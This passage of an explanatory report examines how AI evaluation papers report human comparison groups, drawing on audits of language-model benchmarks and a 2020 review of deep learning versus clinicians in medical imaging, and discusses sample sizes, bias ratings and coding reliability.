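The true number could also be lower, because a paper may describe its human participants only in the main text. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on, compared with 21.2% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse. Abstracts probably mention a comparison with doctors more often than the reasoning setting, but some will still leave the comparison out.

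The researchers expected a human comparison in every paper on medicine, law, education or scientific reasoning, which is too strict for some questions. For example, a study of whether a chatbot gives men and women different medical advice doesn't need to test any doctors.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for such papers, and one item covers the comparison group. They want journals to require three other items before sending a paper to reviewers: the exact model, the level of capability the paper claims to assess, and whether reasoning was on. A paper could therefore meet all three requirements and still give no information about the people it tested.

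### Deep learning against clinicians

Similar concerns arose in medicine before today's language models. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. It found 81 non-randomised studies, and the abstracts of 61 described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians.

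The median study compared the AI with five clinicians, four of them experts, though the number of experts ranged from 1 to 91. If the standard deviation of accuracy among experts were about 8 points, the average of four randomly chosen experts would have a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way. Even a 10-point lead over that average would be weak evidence that the AI beats experts in general.

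Of the 45 studies that tested both experts and non-experts, 41 gave separate results for the experts, so readers could compare AI systems with experts alone. But only four of the 81 studies made their data public, so outsiders could rarely recalculate the results.

Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies (72%) at high risk of bias. They used PROBAST, a tool for assessing models that predict patients' outcomes or diagnoses, so the ratings are not a judgment of the human baselines. Its question about the number of participants refers to patients. Most of the high ratings came from problems with the analysis, such as too few patients or a failure to allow for overfitting, where a model does well on familiar data but worse on new cases. These problems can make the AI look too good even if the study tested the doctors perfectly.

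A randomised trial in the same review shows how much the setting can matter. At eye clinics in China, 350 children had a cataract assessment with or without an AI system. The system's diagnoses were 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants. The same system had reached 98% in an earlier non-randomised test, which would have suggested it was almost as good as the consultants.

Comparison groups may have grown since then, but the evidence is weak. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a later review of cancer research, covers 56 studies, 40 of which compared a model with clinicians. Those 40 studies used a mean of 12 clinicians per model, but the earlier figure of five is a median, which a few large studies affect less. One comparison involved 109 clinicians, and without it the mean would be about 10.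 The review also covers only models validated on outside data, and studies of such models may be better resourced than most.

### How far the audits apply to the whole field

The four main audits sampled different things and coded them in different ways:

| Audit | Sample | Coding | Result on human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 101 papers introducing visual benchmarks | Language model found passages; people checked every entry | 52 had no human baseline |
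| Reed and colleagues | 3 unusually detailed model reports | Usually two analysts, then group discussion | 2 gave human scores on the virology test |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574 papers, mostly from abstracts | Language model, checked against human coders on a sample | At least 790 lacked a comparison where one was expected |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 81 medical imaging studies | At least two people per study | Median of five clinicians |

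Averaging these results would be meaningless. Nagendran and colleagues, for example, included only studies that compared AI with clinicians, so their review can't show how often researchers leave the comparison out. Kang and colleagues can show this for visual benchmarks, but the rate may differ for mathematics or coding benchmarks.

The large sample in *Frontier Lag* makes it much less vulnerable to chance but can't correct for coding errors. If 40% of papers have a human comparison group and the language model misses one in five of those, the result will be about 32% however many papers it reads. When coding whether a paper had a human comparison, the model agreed with the final human coding at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.82 between the two human coders. The model was therefore nearly as consistent as a second person, but some errors remain. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that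 their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two research topics they checked.

All four audits count every paper or report equally, although some human baselines matter far more than others. Missing documentation affects more claims when developers compare hundreds of models with the same human score than when nobody uses the benchmark. An audit that weighted each baseline by how often it is cited would better reflect the claims readers see.

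It would be even more useful to know whether the studies with missing details were poorly done. Researchers could draw a random sample of papers that claim to compare AI with people, read the full texts, and ask the original teams for whatever is missing. If most teams could show that they had used a sound protocol and enough participants, better reporting would solve much of the problem. If many had tested only two or three colleagues, researchers would have to collect new human data.
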